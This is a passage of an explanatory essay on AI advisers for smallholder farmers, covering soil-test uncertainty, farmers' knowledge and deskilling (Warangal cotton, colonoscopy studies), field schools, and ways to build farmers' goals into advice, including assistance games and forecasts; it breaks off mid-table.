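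At the Burkina Faso price, the high end of the nitrogen range costs 82,600 francs per hectare more than the low end. The farmer can't tell from the test whether she needs any phosphorus.

An error matters less if the response curve is fairly flat near the best dose. On the made-up maize curve that peaks at 100 kg of nitrogen, missing the most profitable dose by d kilograms costs about 12.5d² francs. The interval for nitrogen implies a typical error (one standard deviation) of about 30 kg, which would cost 11,250 francs, or a fifth of the gain from the best dose.

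A blanket rate also misses the best dose on most fields. If the best doses in a district typically differ from their average by 30 kg, a blanket rate set at that average loses 11,250 francs too, so the soil test is no improvement. Used on its own, the test does better than a blanket rate only where the best doses vary around their average by more than the test's typical error.

But an adviser doesn't have to choose between them. It can move part of the way from the district average towards the test result:

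dose = average + k × (test result − average), where k = F² / (F² + E²)

F is the typical difference between fields and E is the typical error of the test. With both at 30 kg, k is a half. If the district average is 100 kg and the test result is 160 kg, the adviser should recommend 130 kg. The average loss falls to about 5,600 francs, half the loss from using either method alone, so a test could still be worth buying if it costs less per hectare than that saving.

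Schut and Giller are therefore right that a farmer shouldn't take a single test at face value. The test can still be useful, but a service that prints "160 kg" with no range implies more precision than the test can give.

Farmers may already have better information than soil analysis provides, for free. *Is soil analysis data of real value for smallholder farmers?* says that soil analysis at best reflects what farmers already know, that manured fields are much better than unmanured ones. An app could ask which fields get manure. Farmers may also want less precision than agronomists offer. In the Bagré irrigation scheme in Burkina Faso, researchers worked out new fertiliser doses for rice that earned about $160 more per hectare each season than either the old recommendation or the farmers' own practice. According to the review, farmers didn't follow the new doses exactly, but they did adopt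 the general idea of using more urea and less compound fertiliser.

### Poor but efficient

*Transforming Traditional Agriculture* (1964), by the economist Theodore Schultz, gives a general reason to trust farmers' judgement. A family that has grown the same crops with the same tools for generations has had time to try the alternatives, so it has probably already found any easy improvement. One of Schultz's examples was Senapur, a village in northern India where the economist David Hopper had estimated how much land, labour and bullocks added to the value of different crops. His estimates for each resource were so similar across crops that villagers could have gained little by moving resources from one crop to another.

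Schultz thought these farmers were poor because they had poor seeds and tools, and that they needed new ones and the education to use them. He thought that telling them to rearrange what they already had would do little.

Many seaweed farmers on Nusa Penida, in Indonesia, didn't know some details of their own farming, though their experience makes them look like a good case for his argument. They had been growing seaweed for an average of 18 years, with a harvest about every five weeks. They cut pieces called pods from the last harvest and tie them to lines in shallow water. When Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014), in *Learning Through Noticing*, surveyed 489 of them, nearly all knew the distance between their lines, but 86% couldn't say how big their pods were and 87% wouldn't guess the best size.

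The researchers ran trials with 117 farmers on the farmers' own plots. Sixty-five farmers cut pods as usual, and the researchers sorted these into small, medium and large before planting. The median farmer could expect 7% more income by switching from his average size to the best of the three. The other 52 farmers planted pods of set weights across a wider range, and their predicted gain was 38%. Both figures are estimates from the trial harvests, since nobody measured the farmers' later incomes.

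Farmers had done much better on the distance between pods, which they did notice. The trials compared 15 and 20 cm. The shorter distance was best for 80% of farmers, and most were already using it.

Hanna and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. A farmer can't keep track of everything that might affect a crop. If he believes pod size is unimportant, he doesn't record or remember it, so he never connects it with a good harvest and keeps his belief however many crops he grows. In their model, the resulting loss can far exceed the effort of paying attention.

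More data alone didn't change the farmers' pod size, even though they had watched or helped as the trial crops were planted and weighed. The researchers then gave each farmer a simple table of results from his own plot and talked him through it. Two months later, the trial farmers' pods were about 7 g larger than they would otherwise have been, judging by the comparison group. This is a modest change from the usual 106 g, and the estimate is only marginally significant. The difference between the farmers' responses before and after they received the tables is clearer.

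A standard recommendation to use bigger pods would have been wrong for many of these farmers. In the sorted trial, the largest pods were best for about half of them and the smallest for about 30%.

### When the adviser should defer

Schultz's argument gives an adviser good reason to defer to farmers on familiar methods in familiar conditions. If a farmer has always planted beans between her maize, the adviser should assume she has a reason. Her experience is a weaker guide to a new variety, a newly arrived pest or a fertiliser price that has just doubled. The seaweed farmers show that deference can also be a mistake with old methods, when farmers haven't been paying attention to a factor that matters.

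An AI adviser could find out what a farmer pays attention to by asking what she does now and what she thinks would be best. If she answers both questions precisely, the adviser should have strong evidence before contradicting her. It may have something useful to add if she can't answer.

However, this test conflicts with the case for unwritten knowledge. A rice farmer in Sierra Leone might burn his brush on the right day without being able to say how dry it has to be. An app couldn't distinguish his skill from the seaweed farmers' neglect based on his answer alone.

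Farmers' behaviour is better evidence. The seaweed farmers' pod sizes varied much more than their spacing did, both on a single plot and between farmers, and the trials showed that this variation cost them money. Burning dates vary too, but they follow the weather. If a farmer's choices change for no visible reason, an adviser has grounds to suggest a trial on a few rows. The farmer may also find a trial more persuasive than an instruction. Only about 10% of the seaweed farmers said they would change their methods on the advice of a government or charity, while about 40% said they would in response to results from other plots.

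### Chatbots built for an average user

Some people who build AI advisers worry that these tools leave little room for what farmers know. In *Asking the right questions*, Jones-Garcia, Davis and Singaraju report an April 2025 discussion among 20 members of a consortium working on AI farm advice, including staff of Digital Green and the Gates Foundation. They warn that chatbots may entrench a "deficit-based assumption" that farmers lack knowledge and that developers can fix this from outside with the right content or nudges.

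They also argue that designing for an "average" user hides important differences. Women are less likely to hold title to their land, for example, which affects what advice they can act on. In the hybrid maize example, an adviser designed for the average farmer would have been right about one farmer in three.

The discussion didn't test any chatbot, so it is evidence of what experts fear, not of how often those fears come true. The assumption that farmers lack knowledge is sometimes correct. Tanzanian farmers who received a voucher without advice rarely bought the sulphur fertiliser that most of their fields needed, and the seaweed farmers lacked knowledge that was worth money to them. But it is a mistake to assume this before asking, especially in a place like Kenya, where most of the farmers without hybrid seed had already tried it.

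Testing a chatbot against an answer key taken from manuals won't reveal what local people know but the manuals leave out, such as which ants live behind a house in Malaysia.

One proposal from the discussion is for chatbots to prompt farmers to consult neighbours or an extension agent before acting. This could add knowledge that the developers lack, and it suits people who have always learned about farming by watching and arguing with each other. But Jones-Garcia and colleagues also note that village networks can spread misinformation and exclude people, most often women, so a chatbot may refer a woman to a local farmers' group whose members have never let her speak.

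## Deskilling and the loss of local expertise

Neighbours can fill the gaps in an app's advice only if they still know things the app doesn't. Deskilling means losing, or never developing, the ability to judge and decide without outside instruction. The word covers four situations, which need different evidence and do different amounts of harm.

Relying on an app for spraying dates can change farmers' ability to judge for themselves whether a maize field needs spraying. A farmer who has followed the app for five years may forget, through lack of practice, what early caterpillar damage looks like. A young man who began farming with the app may never have learned to recognise it. Parents may also stop passing the skill on, because a daughter can't learn by watching her father if he no longer walks the rows looking for caterpillars. Or a different skill may replace it, if a farmer forgets the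 early signs but gets good at photographing leaves and noticing when the app has named the wrong insect.

Testing farmers before and after they start using an app would detect fading skills, but it would miss the young man, who had no skill to lose. Detecting his case requires comparing him with people who learned to farm without the app. A break between generations might take twenty years to show. Replacing an old skill with a new one may do no harm, as long as the new skill serves the same purpose.

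### From factories to hybrid corn

The idea of deskilling comes from the study of factory work. Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that employers keep separating the planning of work from the doing of it. Once a machine or set of instructions contains the plan, an employer can replace a skilled worker with someone cheaper and easier to control.

The historian Deborah Fitzgerald applied the idea of deskilling to American maize growers in *Farmers Deskilled* (1993). Before hybrid seed, a farmer picked the best ears from his own field and planted their seed the next year, so he was also a plant breeder, though not always a good one. According to Monthly Review's *The Political Economy of Hybrid Corn*, choosing ears for their looks lowered yields.

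Hybrid seed comes from crossing inbred lines. It yields well for one season, but its offspring are uneven and usually yield less, so the farmer has to buy new seed every year. Use of hybrid seed rose from 13% in 1937 to 88% in 1945. In its 1936 seed catalogue, Funk Brothers told farmers that they might not know which strain to order, and that the company would choose one for them. In Fitzgerald's view, hybrids turned farmers who had developed their own varieties into passive customers.

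It is debatable whether this harmed them. The anthropologist Stephen Brush asks whether today's Corn Belt farmers really know less than their grandfathers, who saved seed but didn't deal with futures markets, large loans and government regulations. An article in Choices, a magazine on agricultural economics, describes a similar change with AI, with farmers doing fewer tasks by hand and spending more time managing systems and interpreting data.

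The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone agrees with Brush about American maize. *Agricultural Deskilling and the Spread of Genetically Modified Cotton in Warangal* (Stone 2007) uses the word "deskilling" only where farmers still need the skill they lack. Professional breeders took over American farmers' breeding work, but the farmers could still choose among recognisable and fairly consistent seeds. A cook at a hamburger chain can do his job without knowing much about cooking, but a farmer has to choose seed even if he can't judge it.

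### How farmers learn to judge a seed

Stone distinguishes environmental learning, in which farmers learn from the results of their own farming, from social learning, in which they learn by copying or talking to other people. He later added didactic learning, which is instruction from outsiders such as seed companies and extension agents. A chatbot's advice would also be didactic learning.

Farmers usually need to combine their own observations with what they learn from neighbours. A farmer who gets 600 kg of cotton from an acre has to know what his neighbours got before he can tell whether his seed did well. If he copies a neighbour's seed, he is relying on somebody having tested it. Copying takes little effort and is often sensible, but people tend to copy those with high status, or whatever most others are doing. When hardly anyone tests the seed, farmers are choosing it only because it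 is popular.

A farmer learns little from his own trials when a product's effects vary a lot from year to year, when he can't be sure what he has bought, or when shops replace it before he knows how it performs. All of this happened with cotton seed in Warangal, a district then in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. Between 2003 and 2005, 37 seed shops in Warangal City sold 125 brands from 61 companies. Of the 78 brands they sold in 2005, only 24 had been on sale since 2003.

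Some packets contained the wrong seed, and some brands differed only in name. A local expert said that Bunny, a popular brand, was identical to four others. Insect outbreaks could also ruin one field and miss the next, so a good harvest was weak evidence that the seed was good.

AI advice could have the same problems. A chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days, and its developers can replace the model behind it without farmers noticing. A farmer who got good advice on pests last year can't be sure that this year's comes from the same system.

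### Cotton fads in Warangal

Stone spent about 45 weeks in the area between 2000 and 2006. His team recorded which brands of cotton seed were bought by random samples of farm households, in four villages in 2003 and nine by 2005. The surveys covered 591 cotton-growing households for the 2004 season and 521 for 2005.

Villages changed seed brands abruptly. In Tekumatla, a brand called JK Durga rose to almost 40% of seed choices in 2004, although its earlier yields had been unremarkable, and fell to 4% a year later. Gemini was the most popular brand in Kalleda in 2004 but never caught on in Ravuru, a village within 4 km with similar soil and the same markets. Stone interviewed 12 of Kalleda's Gemini growers, and none could name a trait that had made them choose the brand, apart from an expected "good yield".

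In Gudeppad, a seed company gave a respected farmer a free box of a new brand, Chitra, and brought other farmers to see the crop. It yielded about 15 quintals an acre (a quintal is 100 kg), while three of his other four brands yielded about 14. Visitors couldn't have seen that difference by looking at a field. Chitra became the village favourite the next year but had almost disappeared by 2005. Of the 25 growers who gave a main reason for choosing it, 16 named the farmer.

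Few farmers tested a brand on a small scale first. In 2003, 59% of seed choices were brands the household had never planted. Of the households trying something new, 70% planted their entire cotton area with new brands. By contrast, Iowa farmers in a classic study of hybrid maize first planted it on a median of 30% of their maize land.

Many cotton farmers also knew little about the seed they were growing. When asked about their main seed, 45% of 520 farmers said they didn't know how much water it needed. In 2005, of the 280 growers of the RCH-2-Bt brand who said they knew its boll size, only 44% correctly answered medium. Random guessing among small, medium and large would have been right about a third of the time.

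The biggest fad was RCH-2-Bt, a Bt cotton genetically modified to produce its own insecticide against bollworms, caterpillars that eat cotton bolls. It made up 45% of seed choices in 2005, although it cost about 1,600 rupees a pack, compared with about 400 for ordinary hybrids. Monsanto, which developed the Bt trait, presented rising sales as evidence that farmers had tested the seed and benefited from it. But Warangal's farmers had rushed to ordinary brands in the same way. The number of people using a product or an app is poor evidence of its value when people mostly copy each other.

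The fads weren't universal. Farmers in Saireddipally, who had more education and better access to information, changed brands more gradually and did more small trials. In Gujarat, farmers bred their own Bt cotton from illegal seed and experimented with it for several seasons, so genetic modification doesn't by itself stop farmers from learning. Esha Shah, who studied Gujarat, points out that poorly paid workers, many of them girls aged 10 to 14, did the delicate work of pollination, so the people with the manual skill were not the people with the knowledge.

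### Did Warangal's farmers lose a skill?

Ten researchers commented on the study when *Current Anthropology* published it. Most accepted the evidence of fads, but several doubted that deskilling explained them.

The political scientist Ronald Herring pointed out that Stone doesn't show that earlier farmers chose seed any better. They may have replanted the same low-yielding cotton out of habit, and India's cotton yields had been the lowest in the world. Stone had no data from before the fads. Elderly farmers told him they used to replant a handful of local varieties without pesticide, but many households had taken up commercial cotton only in the early 1990s. These households probably never learned to judge hybrid seed, which is still a problem but a different one from losing the skill.

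Two other commentators suggested that farmers might not bother to compare brands that were nearly the same. Stone replied that brands differed in how long they took to mature and how much water they needed, and that a disease in 2004 had badly damaged some but not others. He added that people who buy nearly identical toothpastes tend to stick with one brand, so similarity doesn't explain why farmers constantly switched.

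But his yield data suggest that a farmer could have learned very little from running a trial. Yields in 2003 averaged 7.9 quintals an acre, with a standard deviation of 3.3. If one brand truly yields 1 quintal an acre more than another and yields vary that much, it will outyield the other in a comparison of two plots only about 58% of the time. Plots on the same farm would vary less, so a careful trial would identify the better brand more often. Even so, a farmer would need many plots or many years to be confident, and the brand might no longer be sold by then.

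Robert Tripp, who helped with the 2003 survey, thought that farmers' organisations or universities should run trials and publish simple findings, such as which varieties do badly on sandy soil. He didn't want farmers left to recover skills "they may never have had". Many of them had little land to spare for a trial, and a $38 pack of seed is expensive to experiment with.

### Better harvests from seed they couldn't judge

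Farmers who can't judge a product may still benefit from it. *Field versus Farm in Warangal* (Stone, 2010) compared cotton growing in four villages in 2003, just before Bt seed spread, and in 2007, when practically everyone used it. Yields rose 18% and insecticide sprayings fell 55%. Yields rose most in the villages with the least access to information.

Comparing whole villages over time avoids the common problem that better farmers tend to adopt new seed first. In one study in Maharashtra, adopters' ordinary cotton yielded 29 to 43% more than non-adopters'. Rainfall was also very similar in 2003 and 2007, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *New findings in India's Bt cotton controversy*. But comparing two years can't separate the effect of the seed from everything else that changed. The university's *Long-term analysis shows GM cotton no match for insects in India* describes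 a later analysis that attributes India's gains to changes in insecticides and fertiliser instead.

*On the 'failure of Bt cotton'* (2012) suggests using farmers' behaviour to settle disagreements between field studies. That would work well where farmers compare seeds before choosing, but it is risky in Warangal because of the seed fads there.

Stone accepts that Bt cotton seed helped in the field but worries about its effect on the farm as a whole. By 2007, insects that Bt cotton doesn't kill were doing more damage, and farmers who couldn't judge the first product were no better prepared to choose the next one. An AI adviser could similarly raise this year's harvest while its users get worse at deciding what to do when its advice fails.

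### Farmer field schools

Indonesia tried to build up farmers' judgement after insecticides had made a pest problem worse. Brown planthoppers, small insects that suck sap from rice, destroyed large areas of the crop in the 1970s and again in the mid-1980s. Farmers were spraying subsidised insecticides, as the government advised. The sprays killed the spiders and other predators that eat planthoppers, but planthopper eggs survived inside the rice plants, so more spraying could make the outbreaks worse.

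In 1986 the Indonesian government banned 57 insecticides for use on rice, and then phased out its insecticide subsidy. From 1989, with help from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization, it set up farmer field schools. At each school, about 25 farmers met one morning a week for a whole rice season. In small groups, they counted the pests and predators on a sample of plants in the field, drew what they had seen and argued about whether to spray. They also put spiders and planthoppers in a cage together and watched what happened.

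When a farmer asked what an insect was, the trainer was supposed to ask where he had found it and what it was doing. The schools taught farmers to make observations that took only a morning, so they didn't have to judge from a single harvest whether spraying had been worthwhile. About a million Indonesian farmers had attended by the end of the 1990s.

According to early reports, graduates of farmer field schools sprayed much less pesticide. But *Sending Farmers Back to School* (Feder, Murgai and Quizon, 2004) compared the same households in 1991 and 1999 and found no significant effect on yields or pesticide use, either for graduates or for their neighbours. In a companion paper, Feder, Murgai and Quizon found that graduates had learned a modest amount about managing pests and that little of it had reached other farmers. The quality of the schools may have fallen as the programme grew.

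Studies elsewhere found that field schools helped the farmers who attended more. Potato farmers in Peru knew considerably more about pests afterwards, and in Sri Lanka Tripp and two colleagues found that rice farmers used much less insecticide. A 2014 review by Waddington and colleagues found that participants' yields rose by about 13% on average. But the good results came mainly from small pilots, and neighbours generally didn't benefit.

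This is probably because judgement is hard to copy. A neighbour can see that a field school graduate hasn't sprayed, but he can't see her counting spiders and deciding that there are enough. If he copies only the decision, he won't know what to do in a year when the spiders are missing. A field school therefore has to teach nearly everyone directly, and a trainer needs a whole season to teach 25 people. A chatbot can talk to millions of farmers, but it is much less clear that they learn to decide for themselves.

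### Doctors who used AI

Nobody seems to have measured whether farmers, agronomists or extension workers lose skill after using AI. Surveys have covered other questions, such as what advisers want from AI tools. Researchers at the University of Vermont and elsewhere had more than 2,000 crop advisers choose between tools that differed in cost, accuracy and data ownership, but this did not measure how using a tool affects their judgement.

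The closest direct evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then had it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after.

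Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often doctors found at least one growth. The Polish study counted adenomas and the Norwegian one counted polyps of at least 5 mm, so the levels aren't comparable between countries.

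| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In Poland, doctors' unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after AI was introduced. In that later period, they found more with the software on than off, so anyone looking only at those months would have concluded that AI helped. Yet even with AI, they did no better than they had before its introduction.

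But the study wasn't a randomised test of skill loss. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see many more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have been busier or seen different kinds of patients. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy didn't change. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among doctors and calls the result an early signal.

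The Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss after they stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary, because those doctors were still using AI on other days. If so, the Polish doctors may have been paying less attention without having forgotten anything. The Norwegian study is also too small to rule out a modest loss, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in its last stage.

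Neither study transfers easily to farming. The doctors practised constantly, some had decades of experience, and the skill studied was spotting something on a screen. A maize grower may choose a fertiliser dose only once or twice a year, so she gets little practice even without an app, and many farmers who use one never had expert training. She may also have no equivalent of the doctors' days without the software. The medical results make it plausible that reliance on AI changes how people work without it, but we can't tell from them how much skill farmers will lose or how fast.

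### When farmers can't spot bad advice

If farmers lose judgement, they also become less able to refuse advice that doesn't suit them. Suppose an app gives a farmer 100 recommendations and 20 of them are bad for her. She spots 15 of the bad ones and follows the other 5. A few years later, the developers have cut the bad recommendations to 10 in 100, but she has stopped checking carefully and spots only 4. She now follows 6 bad recommendations, one more than before, even though the app gives half as many.

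Her refusals have also fallen, from 15 to 4. The developers will see her acceptance rate rise from 85% to 96% and may well take this as a sign of improvement. They also have fewer refusals to learn from. The World Bank's *No undo button* argues for employing agronomists who can catch bad recommendations before they spread. These agronomists could also lose their skills if they rely on the app, so they will need enough practice without it to recognise bad advice.

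The loss of expertise would matter less if the adviser were good enough. If the developers cut the number of bad recommendations to 2, the farmer would be better off than at the start even if she followed both. But such improvements usually come from better facts, which don't correct a wrong objective such as maximising yield.

However long a farmer uses the app, she won't forget that she has no cash in June. She is more likely to lose the ability to notice problems she has to look for, such as a pest the app has misidentified or a fertiliser dose that adds almost nothing to the harvest.

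Farmers may not be able to learn from their neighbours if they all use the same app. When farmers in a village sow on different dates, they can compare how their crops turn out. If they all sow on the date the app recommends, they can't tell from the harvest whether sowing a week later would have been better. A few farmers who ignore the app could help the others by giving them a comparison.

### AI as a teacher

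An AI adviser could also leave farmers more skilled than they were before. Many have no other teacher, and those who never learned to recognise a pest have no such skill to lose. A farmer can consult a chatbot in her own language on the day the caterpillars appear, and ask as many questions as she likes. The chatbot could prompt her to look under the leaves and guess what the insect is before it gives its own answer. She would then find out within seconds whether she was right, which rarely happens when she has only the crop to go by.

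*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey which suggests that this kind of design matters. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, and others used a version that gave hints written with teachers' help. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but those students then did 17% worse in an exam without AI than students who had never used it. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the loss in the exam. Its users did no better in the exam than students who had studied without AI, so the result is stronger evidence that a chatbot can avoid harming learning than that it can teach.

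The less experienced doctors in Norway had a similar result. They found more polyps while the software marked them, but there was no clear sign that they had learned to find more without it. They didn't have to look for polyps themselves before seeing the software's marks.

For farmers, the evidence is thinner. High, Singh and Nemes (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Extension*, studied whether FarmerChat supports learning. Singh also led the 2024 paper that introduced the chatbot, so the assessment isn't independent, though it is fairly critical. FarmerChat made advice more accessible and personal, but it still tended towards one-way communication with individuals. High and colleagues want it to work through groups that farmers already trust, and to support what they call double-loop learning, in which people question the aims and assumptions behind a practice as well as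 how well they carry it out.

A chatbot could do this with a group that already meets. Members could count insects in their own fields, send in the numbers and discuss the combined results before anyone sprays. The chatbot could also talk farmers through their own results, as the researchers did with the seaweed farmers of Nusa Penida. With records from several hundred farms, it could run the kind of seed trial that no single cotton grower in Warangal could manage.

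Developers may have little incentive to build a chatbot that teaches farmers. A farmer who has learned to tell harmless insects from dangerous ones will ask about them less often, and if the developer measures use by the number of questions answered, this would look like losing a user.

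## Ways to build the farmer's goals into the advice

A developer who wants an adviser to serve the farmer's goals has to decide who weighs those goals against each other. The adviser can ask about the goals and weigh them itself, or it can leave some or all of the weighing to the farmer.

### Asking before advising

The simplest method is for a chatbot to ask the farmer how much cash and spare labour she has, what her family did the last time the rains failed, and whether they eat their maize or sell it. In the formula, her budget then becomes a limit, a day of work gets a price, and her food needs set a minimum harvest. Her account of the last bad year helps to choose what share of seasons counts as the worst when calculating CVaR, the average result over those seasons.

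RiceAdvice, an app from the Africa Rice Center, lets a farmer choose a target yield that suits her budget. An extension agent first takes her through questions about her field, her usual harvest and the fertiliser she can get. *One size fits all?* (Arouna, Michler and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in Kano, Nigeria, in which advice alone raised yields and increased profit by 10%, although farmers used no more fertiliser on average. Some may have used more and others less, as personalised advice should lead them to do.

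The trial doesn't show how much the questions about money contributed, because the app also gives advice on timing and nutrient mix. A later paper, *Is personalized better* (Owusu, Arouna and Narrod, 2023), suggests that farmers would need continued access to both the app and fertiliser to sustain the gains.

Asking what a crop is for can also reveal a goal the developers forgot. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (2026) compared AI nitrogen recommendations for wheat with standard practice in five field trials, three of them at Harper Adams University in England. Yields didn't differ significantly at any site. At one site, the AI system recommended 197 kg of nitrogen per hectare, compared with 320 kg under standard practice. But grain protein was lower under the AI recommendation at all five sites, and millers want wheat with at least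 13% protein. The lower protein didn't push any site below that threshold, because one site reached it under both treatments and the other four reached it under neither. On another farm it could, and a system that didn't ask whether the wheat was for bread or animal feed couldn't take that into account.

People's stated preferences (what they say they want) often differ from their revealed preferences (what they choose). What they say they did can be just as unreliable, as the Malawi voucher trial found. Farmers may also adjust their answers if they think a subsidy or a loan depends on them. Questions about past events are still probably more reliable than questions about attitudes. "How many bags did you buy last year?" has a definite answer, but people interpret "How much risk are you willing to take, from 0 to 10?" differently.

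But behaviour can also mislead, because a farmer who bought one bag last year may have wanted three. If her answers and purchases disagree, the adviser should ask her why before relying on either.

Questions also take time. On the phone services that Collis and colleagues describe, the pauses in ten questions would add about a minute of silence before any advice. An adviser can keep the call short by asking only what could change its recommendation. Based on Asamoah's results for Ghana, for example, it should ask about risk in Atebubu but can skip the question in Kwadaso. It can store the field's size from year to year but has to ask about cash every season.

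### Ruling out what she can't do

An optimiser can treat some of these answers as constraints, meaning conditions that every plan has to meet:

maximise average income, subject to
cash needed ≤ B, days of work needed ≤ L, and every product in stock

B is what the farmer can spend and L is the labour she has. The first site-specific recommendations had no such limits. Chivenge and colleagues note that these recommendations did not consider farmers' finances and still raised yields and profit, so advice without limits can work for farmers who have the money.

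Constraints also limit the damage from a bad objective, as they did for the household that kept 40 of its 100 days of labour for other work. A family can set a limit like that much more easily than it can say how many points a day in the garden is worth.

Hard limits can be too strict, however. Suppose a farmer with one hectare says she has 20,000 francs for nitrogen, which buys 24 kg at the Burkina Faso prices. On the made-up maize curve from the discussion of yield and profit, an optimiser with this limit recommends all 24 kg. But another 1,000 francs of nitrogen would add maize worth nearly 2,300 francs in an average season, and she would want to know that if she could borrow from her sister. The adviser should therefore run the program once more with a looser limit and report how much she would gain.

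If a farmer sets too many limits, there may be no plan that meets them all. She might want to spend nothing, do no extra work and be sure of a tonne of maize in a drought. The reply "no suitable plan" is useless to her, so the adviser should instead name the limit that rules out the most plans and ask whether she could relax it. Another weakness is that somebody has to keep the list of products in stock up to date.

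### Showing several options

The adviser can also show the farmer a short list of options instead of weighing their goals for them. The invented example below is for a hectare of maize where one year in five is dry. Maize is worth 125 francs a kilogram and a bag of urea costs 19,000 francs. The income columns show the value of the harvest minus the cost of the urea.

| Plan | Cash before harvest (francs) | Extra days of work | Harvest, normal year (kg) | Harvest, dry year (kg) | Income, normal year | Income, dry year | Average income |
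|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manure and an extra weeding | 0 | 15 | 1,800 | 900 | 225,000 | 112,500 | 202,500 |
| One bag of urea | 19,000 | 2 | 1,900 | 850 | 218,500 | 87,250 | 192,250 |
| Three bags of urea | 57,000 | 4 | 2,400 | 850 | 243,000 | 49,250 | 204,250 |

An optimiser that maximised average income would recommend three bags to everyone. On average, that plan earns 1,750 francs more than manure, a difference of less than 1%, and no one can predict harvests that accurately. In a dry year, it leaves the family 63,250 francs worse off than manure would. A farmer who saw only the recommendation would not learn how close the decision was or what she was risking.

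Each plan suits some families. Three bags make sense for a family with savings and little time. Manure is best for a family with spare labour and no cash, or one with nothing to fall back on in a drought. One bag gives the lowest average income, but it beats manure for a family whose time is worth more than about 790 francs a day, and it needs a third of the cash of three bags. The developer doesn't have to set weights, such as how much a dry year matters, and so can't get them wrong. The program only has to drop any plan that is no better than another on any count and worse on at least one.

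The closest field evidence is from the Nigerian maize trial, where Maertens and colleagues found that farmers earned more after seeing the return on fertiliser at a range of prices. But those farmers saw several outcomes for one plan, and choosing from a menu of plans is more demanding.

Whoever chooses the plans still has a good deal of power over the farmer's decision. A fertiliser company could offer one, three or five bags and leave out manure, even if every number on its menu was correct. The order also matters, since busy people often take the first option. A menu that works on paper may fail over the phone, because the table's 21 numbers are too many to remember from a voice message. A phone service might do better to compare two plans in words: "Three bags should earn you about the same as manure on average, but much less if the rain fails. Which would you rather have?"

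### Learning the goal from her choices

An adviser that offers a menu every season could learn from what the farmer picks. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out a mathematical model of this idea, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and share one reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

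where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot begins with only a probability for each possible θ, and updates these as it watches her.

In an assistance game, the robot treats a farmer's refusal of its plan as evidence about her goal, and it may do better by asking her a question before it acts. An ordinary optimiser takes its formula as given, so it can treat her refusal only as an obstacle to its plan.

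The model also shows that people may need to act in ways that teach the AI what they value. The paper's example uses paperclips and staples, but it works just as well with crops. Suppose a farmer plants two rows, and then an AI planner plants the main field with 90 rows of maize, 90 rows of beans or 50 rows of each. She values a row of maize at 0.49 and a row of beans at 0.51. If she considered only her own rows, she would plant both with beans. The planner would conclude that she wants beans and plant 90 rows, worth 45.9 to her. If she plants one row of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own rows, but a planner that understands the signal plants 50 rows of each, worth 50. This only works if she knows how the planner will interpret her choice, and few farmers could know that about an app.

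An adviser that infers a farmer's goals from her choices learns slowly, because she chooses a plan only once a season. Suppose it considers three explanations equally likely: she wants the highest average income, she puts dry years first, or she has no cash. It expects her to choose the manure plan with a probability of 20% if she wants the highest average income, 80% if she puts dry years first, and 100% if she has no cash. After she has chosen manure two years running, the adviser gives only a 2% probability to the income explanation. But it still gives 38% to caution about dry years and 60% to lack of cash, which call for different advice. It would learn more by asking whether she would choose the same plan if someone lent her the money than by observing a third season.

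Learning from harvests is slower still, because of the weather. In the simulation of southern Mali by Gautron and colleagues, the algorithm compared ten nitrogen plans on seven types of soil. Only 4% of the 500 farmers had the rarest soil, so about 12 people tested plans on it in a typical year. The algorithm's task was also easier than in an assistance game, because the researchers had already fixed the goal. A real farmer's goal may change before the adviser has learned it, for example when her son finds a job in town.

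Choices can reflect ignorance, too. A system that watched the seaweed farmers of Nusa Penida would have seen them plant pods of all sizes, and might have concluded that they didn't mind earning less. For now, assistance games are more useful to developers as a way to think about refusals than as software to install. The experiments in the 2016 paper used a simulated robot on a small grid.

### Giving the farmer a forecast instead of an instruction

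Sometimes a farmer needs only one more fact and can do the rest herself. Farmers in Telangana, in southern India, must decide how much to plant before they know when the monsoon will begin. An early start generally means a longer and better season. *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments* (Burlig, Jina and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of giving farmers a good forecast about 40 days ahead.

The experiment covered 250 villages in 2022, with about five farmers in each. In early May, the researchers had farmers divide beans among two-week periods to show when they expected the rains. Some expected them four weeks earlier than others. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that farmers in 100 randomly chosen villages then received a forecast, with no advice on how to act on it. The forecast was that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and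 19 June, with a dry spell afterwards and continuous rain from 29 June.

The forecast predicted an average season, which was worse than optimistic farmers expected and better than pessimistic farmers expected. The table compares farmers in villages that received the forecast with farmers elsewhere who started with similar expectations.

| What the farmer had expected | Land planted | Spending on inputs | Share growing a cash crop |
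|---|---|---|---|
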